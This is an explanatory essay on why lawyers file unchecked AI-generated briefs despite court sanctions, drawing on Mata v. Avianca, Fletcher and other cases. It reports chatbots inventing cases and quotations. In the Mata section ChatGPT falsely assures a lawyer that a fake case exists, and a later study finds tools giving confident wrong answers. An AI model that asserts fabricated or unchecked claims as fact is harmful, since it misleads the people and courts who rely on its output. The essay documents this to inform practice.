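# Why lawyers skip verification of AI output despite known sanctions

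## The duty to check AI output and how it is enforced

Since 2023, courts in the United States and elsewhere have penalised lawyers for filing documents that rely on decisions, quotations or legal rules that an AI system made up. Such false content, which an AI model presents as fact, is called hallucination. Lawyers can catch it through verification, which means checking the output against the source before relying on it, and long-standing professional rules require this. A lawyer who fails to check risks a sanction, a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct in a case. These sanctions are widely publicised, but lawyers who know of them still file unchecked AI output.

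Invented citations are especially damaging in common-law systems, where judges decide cases largely by reference to earlier decisions. A lawyer's written argument, or brief, therefore relies on citations. Each citation gives the parties' names, a volume and page in a printed series, the court and the year. For example, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" points to page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

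### How a language model produces a case that does not exist

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, or piece of a word, from patterns in the very large body of text it was trained on. Legal citations have a rigid form and occur often in that text, so a model reproduces the form almost perfectly. But the page number for a particular case is an isolated fact that may appear in the training text a handful of times or never, and a model cannot derive it from general patterns. Unless the system looks the number up, or its training has made it likely to decline, it produces a probable number instead. The same process generates correct and invented citations, and they look alike on the page.

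The Eleventh Circuit citation above is an example. It belongs to "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a fake decision that ChatGPT generated for a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz. Judge P. Kevin Castel detailed its flaws in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. The volume number and year are consistent with each other, but the citation leads to a decision of a different court. The docket number belongs to an unrelated case. All three judges named on the panel are real, but one sits on another court. Each detail is plausible by itself, and only someone who looked them up would find that they don't belong together.

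Schwartz's prompts made matters worse. He first told ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit on a passenger's claim, then asked it for supporting case law, and then typed "show me more cases". A request like that presupposes that such cases exist, so the most likely continuation is a list of cases, even if none exist.

### Three errors and two checks

The best-known error is citing an invented case. Two others are attributing a false quotation to a real case and citing a real case for a point it does not support. All three appeared in the briefs that led the Ninth Circuit to discipline two California immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Their opening brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland", which never existed, and attributed a sentence to *Kamalthas v. INS* that does not appear in that decision. Their reply brief cited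 another real decision, *Zahedi v. INS*, for a holding about affidavits, a subject *Zahedi* does not discuss.

Lawyers can check for these errors in two ways. An existence check means looking up whether a cited case is real. It is quick, since free websites display a decision when the user types in its citation, and it catches invented cases if the user also compares the names. It does not catch false quotations or real cases that don't support the point. A support check means reading the cited case to see whether it contains the quotation and supports the point. This catches all three errors, because nobody can read a case that does not exist, but it takes much longer. A text search can settle whether a quotation is genuine, but deciding whether a case supports an argument takes judgment, and the Ninth Circuit conceded that some of these inaccuracies are hard to tell apart from poor legal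 reasoning.

Sethi's attempt to repair his brief shows that a case can pass an existence check without supporting the point it is cited for. He told the court that "Eduardo v. Garland" was a typographical error for *Udo v. Garland*, which is a real case. The brief had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, while distinguishing an earlier case in which they had "little probative value".

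Checking that a cited case says what the brief claims has become more important as the tools have improved. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five serious misstatements in a single reply brief, but no invented cases, so a lawyer who checked only that each cited case existed would have found nothing wrong. One of the misstatements was that an earlier appeals court had reversed a sanctions award, when that court had affirmed it.

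Neither check reveals what a draft leaves out. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, James Bryan Williams (2026) points out that when a draft omits a controlling decision, nothing in the text shows the omission, so a lawyer can discover it only by redoing the research.

### The duty to read what one cites

In US federal trial courts, the duty rests chiefly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Whoever signs or presents a filing certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing that law. The signing lawyer is responsible for the filing's content no matter who or what drafted it. A lawyer who later learns that a citation is false and keeps relying on it can also violate the rule. The lawyer's firm shares the responsibility unless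 there are exceptional circumstances. Appeals courts enforce a similar duty through their own rules, which allow them to discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming" a member of their bar.

Besides the rules of procedure, lawyers must follow the rules of professional conduct that each state adopts, and they can lose their licence to practise for breaking them. Three duties matter most here. The duty of competence requires the knowledge and skill that a matter reasonably demands, and New York's official commentary extends this to the benefits and risks of the technology a lawyer uses. The duty of candour forbids knowingly false statements of law to a court and requires the lawyer to correct any already made. The duty of supervision requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the work of juniors and assistants under their authority meets the same standards.

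The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national association of US lawyers, applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it is the national reference point. According to the ABA, the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

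Williams objects that this standard requires evidence that lawyers do not have. To decide how much to check a tool's output, they need to know how often the tool fails at the task, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice, and no body of evidence covers all three for legal AI. The objection is strong for open-ended work such as summarising files or comparing drafts. It is weaker for citations in court papers, because checking them is a well-defined task and judges have left lawyers little room to vary how much they check. The Ninth Circuit told its bar to "read everything cited in a court filing", whether or not AI had drafted it.

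Apart from its wording, that instruction is older than AI. In 1990 the Supreme Court described Rule 11 as an incentive to "stop, think and investigate more carefully" before filing. Castel cited two rulings about lawyers who had misused real cases without AI. In 1993 a judge of the same New York court admonished a lawyer who had not disclosed that their only supporting decision had been vacated on appeal. In 2013 an appeals court rebuked a lawyer for using ellipses to change what a decision held.

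Courts have nonetheless disagreed about whether AI needs its own rule. The Fifth Circuit, Elrod's court, considered making filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many commenters thought the existing rules made this unnecessary, and the court dropped the plan in favour of a notice reminding lawyers to review their filings. New York, by contrast, has had a policy in force since June 2026 that offers judges a model rule on AI-assisted filings. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), another state amended its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording clearly requires an existence check, and arguably a support check.

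### *Mata v. Avianca*

In the first widely known case, Roberto Mata sued Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight. The airline argued that he had sued too late. Schwartz researched Mata's reply with ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read the document for style but did not look up any of the cases.

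Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions. The court could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He filed excerpts, which had also come from ChatGPT. The plaintiff's lawyers did not begin to admit what had happened until May 25, after the court had threatened sanctions. They eventually acknowledged that six of the decisions did not exist.

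On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also required them to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He objected that LoDuca had signed without making any inquiry, which he considered bad faith, while an inadequate inquiry might have been merely unreasonable.

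### From discovery to sanction

Later proceedings have mostly followed the same course. Opposing lawyers often discover the invented cases because they try to read the cases cited against them, but they cannot be relied on to catch them. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers did not flag the invented cases, and Rounds came across them while preparing for oral argument.

Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes the sanctions against Arleesha Wilson, a lawyer. In 2025 the city of Cleveland told a federal court that four cases in her brief for the opposing party did not exist. The judge could not find them either, and ordered Wilson to supply copies or explain why she could not. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. The judge then called a hearing, where Wilson first offered three other cases and admitted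 using AI only when the judge asked. In October 2025 the court imposed a $7,500 penalty. The local bar association brought its own complaint, which covered this and four other client matters. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, Wilson had paid none of the $7,500. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely on November 24, 2026.

Most of these proceedings center on a show-cause order, in which a court tells a lawyer to explain why they should not be sanctioned. In *Order to Show Cause*, Castel (2023) gave LoDuca about three weeks to answer in writing, set a hearing date and told him to name any witnesses he wished to call. An opponent can also start the process by motion, but Rule 11 then gives the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Because the lawyer gets no such grace period when the court acts on its own, the federal appeals court for New York requires a finding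 of bad faith in those cases, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

How a lawyer behaves after the error is discovered strongly affects the sanction. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers in *Mata* had come clean early, and Elrod thought a lesser sanction would have been likely if the lawyer in *Fletcher* had been forthcoming. The judges in *LNU v. Blanche*, as quoted by the law firm Steptoe, saw "no upside to denying the use of generative AI". The size of a sanction is therefore a poor guide to how severely courts punish the missed check alone, since many of the heavier penalties also punish a cover-up.

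### The range of sanctions

Rule 11 limits a sanction to what will deter the lawyer and others from repeating the conduct, and judges have interpreted that limit very differently. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public list of AI hallucination decisions. The mild sanctions it lists for November 2025 include a warning alone, a public censure, and an order that a Vermont lawyer file the ruling in all their pending cases in the state's Superior Court.

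Modest fines remain common. The lawyer in *Fletcher* was fined $2,500 in February 2026, and that November a Delaware federal magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Much larger sums usually come from orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes several such awards from March 2026 alone. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and added more than $30,000 in fees. In an Alabama case, *Heimkes*, the fees came to more than $55,000, and the judge recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

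Clients can also lose their cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and imposed a $15,500 penalty and more than $90,000 in fees after repeated violations of court rules that went beyond the false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions on a lawyer and then, in October 2026, ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use.

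The gravest sanctions restrict the right to practise. In June 2026 a Mississippi federal judge removed all four lawyers, on both sides, from a case and barred two of them from her district for two years. The Ninth Circuit fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended both for six months. *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026) then extended Sethi's suspension to the immigration courts, where much of an immigration lawyer's work takes place. Regulators outside the United States have begun to impose similar sanctions. A Canadian tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT, possibly the country's first suspension to rest partly on AI use (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license*). A UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer for repeatedly failing to verify (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case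 citations*).

### Public warnings and continued filings

Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the problem persists despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. In 2026, Williams counted more than 2,290 incidents in the Charlotin database, which also covers people who represent themselves. Elrod concluded that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse for filing unverified AI output, if it ever had been.

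Ignorance is a poor explanation for the conduct of Heather Hersh, the lawyer before Elrod. In June 2025 a magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in an earlier case and warned that similar conduct would probably bring a fine. Elrod does not connect that case to AI. Hersh then swore in a declaration that her firm had taken measures to reinforce diligence and candour. About three months later she filed the brief with the 16 fabricated quotations.

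## What lawyers say when caught, and how far to believe it

Most of the evidence on why lawyers skip verification comes from lawyers whom a court has already caught, usually in their replies to show-cause orders. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) covers 50 federal rulings on lawyers' AI hallucinations under Rule 11, from *Mata* in June 2023 to November 2025, and 48 of them followed such an order. The replies are public and often detailed, but the lawyers wrote them to avoid or reduce a penalty.

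### The reviews of autumn 2025

The technology news site 404 Media gathered many of these replies for *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025. Its reporters started from the Charlotin database, which then listed more than 410 cases worldwide, and pulled court records for dozens of US cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologized. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers directly, but very few responded. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Others blamed computer failures, illness, family emergencies, their own carelessness and pressure to take on more work. 404 Media quoted examples at length but published no counts, so it is unclear how much more often lawyers blamed assistants than anything else.

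In November 2025 another technology site, Ars Technica, reviewed 23 cases in which courts had sanctioned lawyers. It found that the most common excuse was not knowing that AI had been used. This is consistent with 404 Media's finding, because a lawyer who signs someone else's draft can give both explanations. A Florida lawyer in 404 Media's collection gave both, saying that a hired paralegal had written the brief and that he had not realised it contained AI-generated content.

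*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* is a larger study that describes these lawyers but doesn't examine why they failed to check. Pfefferkorn downloaded the Charlotin database on October 9, 2025 and kept the US cases that involved lawyers or paralegals. After she removed a duplicate and two misclassified cases, 114 remained. She read the court orders and looked up the lawyers' firms, sometimes guessing whether a lawyer practised alone. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 90% were small: 65 were solo practices and 51 had between two and 25 lawyers. The false material came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defence in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, and Westlaw's AI tools were second with six.

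This evidence doesn't show how common each cause is. Charlotin's list has columns for the AI tool, the type of false content and the sanction, but none for the lawyer's reason. Lawyers may often not have given one. In early 2026, the list had 21 entries about lawyers dated January 9 to 23, and 19 of them listed the AI tool only as "Implied".

The reviews are also increasingly out of date. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker on which more than half of the court matters date from 2026, after the reviews appeared. Their age matters most for pleas of ignorance. Lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they didn't know AI could fabricate information, but according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), ethics guidance has substantially weakened that defence since 2024.

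### What a good explanation is worth

Some explanations are legal defences. New York's federal courts must find bad faith before sanctioning a lawyer on their own initiative, so an honest mistake can defeat a sanction altogether. In *Hall v. Academy Charter School*, one of the rulings Rodriguez collected, a New York federal judge declined to impose a monetary sanction for three invented cases because the lawyer's conduct did not support finding bad faith. Lawyers in such courts therefore have a strong reason to say they did not know the cases were invented.

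Contrition can also help. In another of Rodriguez's cases, an Oregon judge imposed no sanction after reading what the lawyers had done and promised to do to put things right. By contrast, the Oregon court in *Couvrette* complained that the lawyer it fined had not been "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

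The pattern holds in a larger sample of 100 recent, resolved US cases involving lawyers, which Adam Feldman reviewed for *After the Hallucination* (2026). Serious consequences were markedly less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the error, and more common when the lawyer shifted blame or misled the court. Candour may not have caused the lighter outcomes, since lawyers with smaller errors may find it easier to confess. Nearly every case with a grave original error ended in a serious consequence.

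Candour sometimes earns a lighter sanction, but not always, and lawyers cite it when they ask for one. In the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Lafontant v. Coolidge CLK* (2025), a lawyer asked for a lighter sanction than the same court had given another lawyer two months earlier, arguing that he had accepted responsibility immediately. The judge credited his "candor and sincerity", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, but imposed the same $1,000 fine, hour of training and disciplinary referral.

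With these incentives, apologies tend to follow a formula. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) describes apologies that lawyers made in May 2026 for fake quotations in a case about mass layoffs by the Trump administration. One lawyer said he had never before used an AI platform to draft a brief, and a founding partner said the firm already had AI policies and would add training. All of that may be true, but a lawyer who had decided not to check would have good reason to write the same thing.

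### Accounts that judges tested

Laci Hamilton was the lawyer whose sanction served as the comparison in *Lafontant*. Her case, the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Nora v. M & A Transport, Inc* (2025), shows that a lawyer's explanation can be wrong about the cause. In June 2025 Hamilton filed a motion to move her client's lawsuit to another court, and the defendants flagged three suspicious citations. Hamilton replied that she had "mistakenly verified" them with Westlaw Precision, an AI-assisted research tool, and now understood that it could generate fictitious authorities.

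Judge Susie Morgan asked for the research history. Hamilton filed hers, but it did not contain the three citations. She then said that another lawyer at her firm had emailed them to her. She testified that this lawyer's research history was unavailable because the lawyer had since been suspended from practice. Under oath, Hamilton said she had "assumed" the citations came from Westlaw because she did all her research there. She agreed that they had not, and confirmed that she had not looked at her search history before blaming Westlaw. Morgan treated the false account as a second violation of Rule 11, separate from the failure to check the citations.

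Hamilton had in fact relied on a colleague, but 404 Media's heading for the case is that a Louisiana lawyer "blames Westlaw". Anyone who believed her first account would count the case as misplaced trust in a legal-specific tool. Pfefferkorn's figures for tools could have the same problem, since a court may know which tool a lawyer used only because the lawyer named it.

Innocent Chinweze, a New York lawyer for more than twenty years, gave several explanations for citing seven nonexistent cases while representing landlords in a dispute over unpaid rent (Thermos, 2025, *Idehen v Stoute-Phillip*). In a 94-page document filed on the morning of his hearing, he said that he had used Microsoft's Copilot without knowing it could fabricate cases, that illness had caused him vertigo and confusion, and that his computer had malware and his citations had changed between drafting and filing. He never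 produced the original draft. At the hearing he asked for a postponement so that a computer expert could testify about the malware, but he dropped the malware claim after the lunch break.

Judge Kimon Thermos believed Chinweze's claim about Copilot but not his claim about hacking. Chinweze also testified that he had been rushing, but he did the research on April 9, did not file until April 21, and admitted that he had not read the cases in between. His plea of ignorance cannot explain why he then offered, in the 94 pages, ten real cases, most of them irrelevant, as what he had meant to file. Some of the case summaries carried a notice that AI had helped to write them and that users should read the full case. Thermos wrote that a plain admission and apology would probably have led to a sanction alone. He fined Chinweze $1,000 and also referred him to the body that disciplines lawyers.

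The malware story, even if true, might explain how false citations got into the document, but not why the lawyer filed it without looking them up. Chinweze seems to have accepted this. He maintains that he was hacked but says he "should have caught it", according to Hell Gate's local news report *Queens Judge Fines Landlord's Attorney For Using 'Incoherent' AI Slop*. Many of the explanations in 404 Media's collection, including those that blame an editing program, also don't explain why the lawyer didn't check the citations.

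In *Fletcher*, Elrod's court checked the story of a lawyer, Hersh, in unusual detail. She first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", and later named six sources. Three were free websites, where the court read the summaries of every case she had cited and found none of the false quotations. The fourth, Google Scholar, has no summaries, and the last two were generative AI products. Elrod did not believe Hersh's claim that she had used AI only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs, but saw no reason to doubt that she first learned of the errors from the court.

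Courts do accept some explanations. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a case on Charlotin's list, a California federal court accepted in January 2026 that a lawyer who cited a non-existent case had relied on Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. The court found neither recklessness nor bad faith and denied sanctions.

Some parts of a lawyer's account are therefore easier to believe than others. Judges can often test claims about where a citation came from, because searches and emails leave records, but they can seldom disprove what a lawyer claims to have believed about AI, because there is usually no record of it. The admission that nobody read the cases is the most credible part, since it damages the lawyer and the invented citations support it. Claims to have checked deserve more suspicion. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes an appeal in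 which a lawyer said that the AI-assisted papers had been checked, although the five filings cited at least 23 fabricated cases.

### Who is missing from the record

The Charlotin database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out lawyers who filed unchecked AI output that happened to be correct, those whose errors nobody noticed, and firms where a colleague caught the error before filing. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) adds that the details of the database's data collection are not openly documented.

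None of the reviews has a comparison group of lawyers who used AI under similar conditions and did check its output, which limits what can be concluded from lawyers' explanations. If lawyers who check their citations are just as busy as those who don't, a heavy workload cannot by itself explain why only some of them check. The reviews also cannot be used to estimate how often lawyers skip verification, because that would require knowing how many filings were prepared with AI and how many of those were checked.

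The predominance of small firms is hard to interpret for the same reason. Pfefferkorn describes the US profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up a large share of the cases even if firms of every size were equally careless. She does not compare her 90% with their share of court filings, so it is unclear whether they are overrepresented. Larger firms may also have staff who check citations before filing, which would make an equally careless lawyer there less likely to be caught. Small firms may be less able to afford good research databases. The excess of plaintiffs' lawyers might also partly reflect firm size, if plaintiffs' firms tend to be smaller.

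Luck affects which cases become widely known. A Hawaii lawyer who had been fined $100 by a court told 404 Media that other local lawyers had been sanctioned too, but that their cases were almost impossible to find unless you knew what to search for. The lawyer's own case became known because a news outlet reported on it.

### One failure, several causes

A false citation reaches a court only if every chance to stop it fails, so most of these incidents have more than one cause. A Texas lawyer's account to the court, quoted by 404 Media, is typical. He said his office had computer trouble, his usual assistant was away, and a law clerk who had never filed anything before wrongly believed that a response was due that day. The clerk had used AI to draft the response without telling him. He read the draft but did not thoroughly examine the cases.

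If that account is accurate, an experienced assistant, a correct calendar or a rule about AI might each have prevented the error, and half an hour spent reading the cited cases would have prevented it. Each missing safeguard was a cause, and it makes little sense to single one out as the real cause. But a lawyer writing to a judge will tend to emphasise the most forgivable one.

The explanations nevertheless fall into six types, and different evidence bears on each.

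| Explanation | What it claims | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief about the tool | The lawyer took a chatbot for a search engine or did not know that it could invent cases | Earlier warnings to the lawyer; conduct after learning of the risk |
| Trust in a legal product | The lawyer thought that a tool sold for legal research needed no checking | Search histories; measured error rates; what the seller promised |
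| Delegation | Someone else prepared the draft, and the signing lawyer assumed it was sound | Emails, drafts and firm procedures |
| Time and money | A deadline, workload, illness or the cost of research got in the way of checking | Court timetables; the time between drafting and filing; the price of a check |
| Automation bias | The lawyer knew the output could be wrong but accepted it anyway, without deciding to take a risk | Experiments on people who review a machine's output |
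| Choice | The lawyer judged that checking was not worth the effort | Repeat offences; changes in behaviour when penalties rise |

Lawyers' replies seldom mention automation bias or a deliberate choice to skip verification, but this is weak evidence that either cause is rare. People affected by automation bias may not notice it, so they can't easily report it. A Washington lawyer in 404 Media's collection came close to describing it, writing that they had never had a problem with the AI tool from Lexis, a legal research company, and had failed to heed its warning to double-check citations. Lawyers who skip verification by choice have a reason not to say so, because that would be close to admitting bad faith. The Hawaii lawyer told the court that they had failed to ensure every citation was accurate, but told a reporter by phone that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is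 only a problem for those who get caught.

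## The belief that a chatbot is a search engine

A search engine points to documents that somebody has already written, so someone who finds a court decision through one may wonder whether it is relevant or still good law, but rarely whether it exists. A lawyer who thinks a chatbot works the same way sees no need to check that a case exists. If this belief is the cause, lawyers who file invented cases are unaware of the risk, and the threat of a sanction cannot make them guard against it.

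A general-purpose chatbot is easy to mistake for a search engine because it answers typed questions within seconds, and its answers to everyday questions are usually right. Good results then strengthen the belief. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* illustrates how correct output can precede an invented case, using a simplified mathematical model of one part of a language model. Given a request based on *Mata*, the simplified model produces six steps of sound legal analysis before it invents a case. It is too simple to show how often this happens with real tools, but the danger is plausible. A lawyer who tries a chatbot on familiar law will mostly get correct answers and may then rely on it for an unsettled question, where there are few real cases to find and the chatbot is more likely to invent one.

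### *Mata* and Michael Cohen

At the sanctions hearing in *Mata* in June 2023, Schwartz testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like, a super search engine". ChatGPT did not search the web in early 2023.

Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine made checking seem unnecessary, and it also gave him an innocent explanation when a check failed. He testified that he had looked for the full text of "Varghese" before citing it and could not find it. He cited it anyway because, as quoted in Castel's opinion, he "just never thought it could be made up". He supposed that ChatGPT had found the case somewhere and that it might be unpublished or hard to get.

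The explanation was weak. An experienced lawyer had reason to doubt that "Varghese" was unpublished, because the citation placed it in the *Federal Reporter*, which prints published decisions. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. His question suggests that he had some doubt, but he asked the same tool that had supplied the case. Castel accepted that Schwartz was at first mistaken about ChatGPT, but found that Schwartz later avoided confirming what he had good reason to suspect.

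Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer, gave a similar account six months later. Cohen had lost his licence after a criminal conviction and was asking a New York federal court to end his post-prison supervision early. Bard, a Google chatbot since renamed Gemini, produced three nonexistent cases, which Cohen sent to his lawyer, David Schwartz (no relation to the lawyer in *Mata*), who cited them in a motion. Cohen told the court that he had understood Bard to be "a super-charged search engine" and had often found accurate information with it.

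Judge Jesse Furman believed Cohen. He reasoned that it would have been irrational for Cohen to supply cases he knew were fake, because his lawyer, the government or the court would probably discover them and Cohen would suffer. In March 2024 Furman declined to sanction Cohen or his lawyer because he found no bad faith.

Furman's reasoning is good evidence that people can sincerely believe a chatbot is a search engine, but it applies only to Cohen. The lawyer who signed the motion thought another of Cohen's lawyers had found the cases, so his mistake was not about Bard. Cohen's belief explains how the invented cases got into the draft, but not why the signing lawyer filed them without reading them.

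The belief also explains only part of the failure when the signing lawyer holds it. Even if Bard had been a search engine and the three cases had been real, someone would still have had to read them to learn whether they helped Cohen. Believing that a tool retrieves real cases is a reason to skip checking that the cases exist, but not to skip checking that they support the argument.

The way chatbots present their answers may partly explain why lawyers skip verification. A search engine mostly returns links, and the user must open a document to learn what it contains. A chatbot gives the case name, the holding and often a quotation in a single answer, so a lawyer can write the whole argument without opening anything. Lawyers who believe the answer comes from a real document may feel they have in effect read it.

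### AI summaries above search results

The search-engine belief has since become partly true, which makes it harder to correct. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and the major search engines often place an AI-written summary above their links. A lawyer who reads such a summary has searched the internet, but the summary can include statements that appear on none of the pages the search found.

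*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer products on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law, asking each for a verdict, the relevant statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Perplexity, which retrieves live web pages for every question, reached the right conclusion in 46 scenarios. In nine of its 14 errors, it gave a confidence score of 9 or 10. One error was an invented seven-day period for fixing a breach of contract, where the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. ChatGPT, in its ordinary web version, got 53 right and made four errors with high confidence.

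The confidence scores may be inflated, because the researchers told the tools to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. The test also covered only one area of law, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere. But the test does show that a tool can search the web and still invent a legal rule. Lawyers may also believe that a product sold for legal research is a search engine, and that mistake is more understandable.

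Some lawyers say they did not recognise an AI summary as AI. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, which the High Court of England and Wales decided in June 2025, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases. She denied using AI tools but said she might have searched with Google or Safari and relied on AI summaries without realising what they were. The judges did not accept her account and thought she had either deliberately included fake cases or used generative AI and untruthfully denied it. Her explanation is convenient and hard to disprove because almost anyone who uses a search engine now sees such summaries.

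The same court dealt with a less clear case in autumn 2026, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had charged a boy over an alleged offence when he was 11. In April 2026 Ravinder Dhillon, a senior Crown prosecutor, decided to continue the prosecution and wrote a record of the decision that referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal case. The chief Crown prosecutor confirmed Dhillon's decision six days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the CPS disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers in October, and they then discovered that *R v J* did not exist.

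Dhillon told the court that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers argued that the legal points she had drawn from *R v J* were not in that case either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge to the prosecution. They had already rejected the criticisms of the legal principles in the record, so the false citation made no difference to the outcome.

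The judges did not explain how *R v J* got into the record, and they did not mention AI. The AI explanation comes from the Guardian, which understood that an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. According to Bot Mutiny, the CPS told the newspaper that the error came "from conducting legal research using the internet". In accounts of the judgment, Dhillon said she had cited the wrong case. A lawyer may therefore have mistaken an AI summary for a search result, but nobody has established this.

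If the Guardian is right, the case exposes a weakness in rules about AI. The CPS had already published a policy in June 2025 that a suitably qualified and trained person should check AI outputs, according to EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026). But people can follow such a rule only if they realise they are looking at AI output. A prosecutor who typed a question into a search box might not have thought the rule applied.

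The CPS knew of the danger before Dhillon wrote the record. Seven weeks earlier, in a letter dated March 3, 2026, it accepted that it had used inaccurate citations in an extradition case, the Law Gazette reported. The judge in that case later warned about using AI without proper oversight, "particularly for legal research", as quoted in Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. It is unknown whether Dhillon had heard about the extradition case. After the error in her record, the CPS reminded staff to cite case law from trusted legal sources. This instruction may work better than a rule about AI, because lawyers can follow it without knowing which parts of a search page are AI-generated.

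### Chatbots as editors and summarisers

In other recent cases, the lawyer did not ask the chatbot for legal research. *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court decision from September 2025, concerned briefs with fabricated quotations, including 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief. The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, said that he had written the drafts himself and used ChatGPT to "enhance" them. He then ran the result through other AI platforms to check for errors and filed it without reading it through. The court fined him $10,000 and held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file.

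On this account, Mostafavi treated ChatGPT as an editor that would improve his wording without changing the authorities he cited. But a language model asked to strengthen a legal argument produces text that resembles strong legal arguments, which usually contain quotations from cases, and nothing in the request prevents it from adding some. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases when asked to do research might still not expect them to do so when asked to edit.

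Mostafavi thought the briefs needed checking, so his case does not fit the strongest form of the explanation. He mistakenly supposed that other chatbots could check them. A chatbot can detect an ungrammatical sentence or a self-contradictory argument, but it needs the text of the decision to tell whether a quotation is genuine. Without that text, it can only assess whether the quotation seems plausible, and fabricated quotations usually do. Schwartz had made much the same mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real.

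Lawyers' claims that they used AI to edit a draft deserve some suspicion, because editing sounds better than using it for research. Elrod rejected such a claim from Hersh in *Fletcher*.

Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials. He expected "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report. His brief contained made-up police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. Some of the false testimony apparently described the shooter's dark pants and white shirt. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to the attorney disciplinary board.

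Aarons had more reason for confidence than Schwartz, because the facts were in the documents he had supplied and ChatGPT did not have to find them. A model is less likely to make things up when it has the source, but it can still add plausible details to a summary of a murder trial, such as a description of the shooter's clothes. The usual checks would not have helped him, because no legal database lists the witnesses at a trial. He needed to compare the summary with the transcript, which takes much longer than looking up a citation and uses up much of the time a summary is meant to save.

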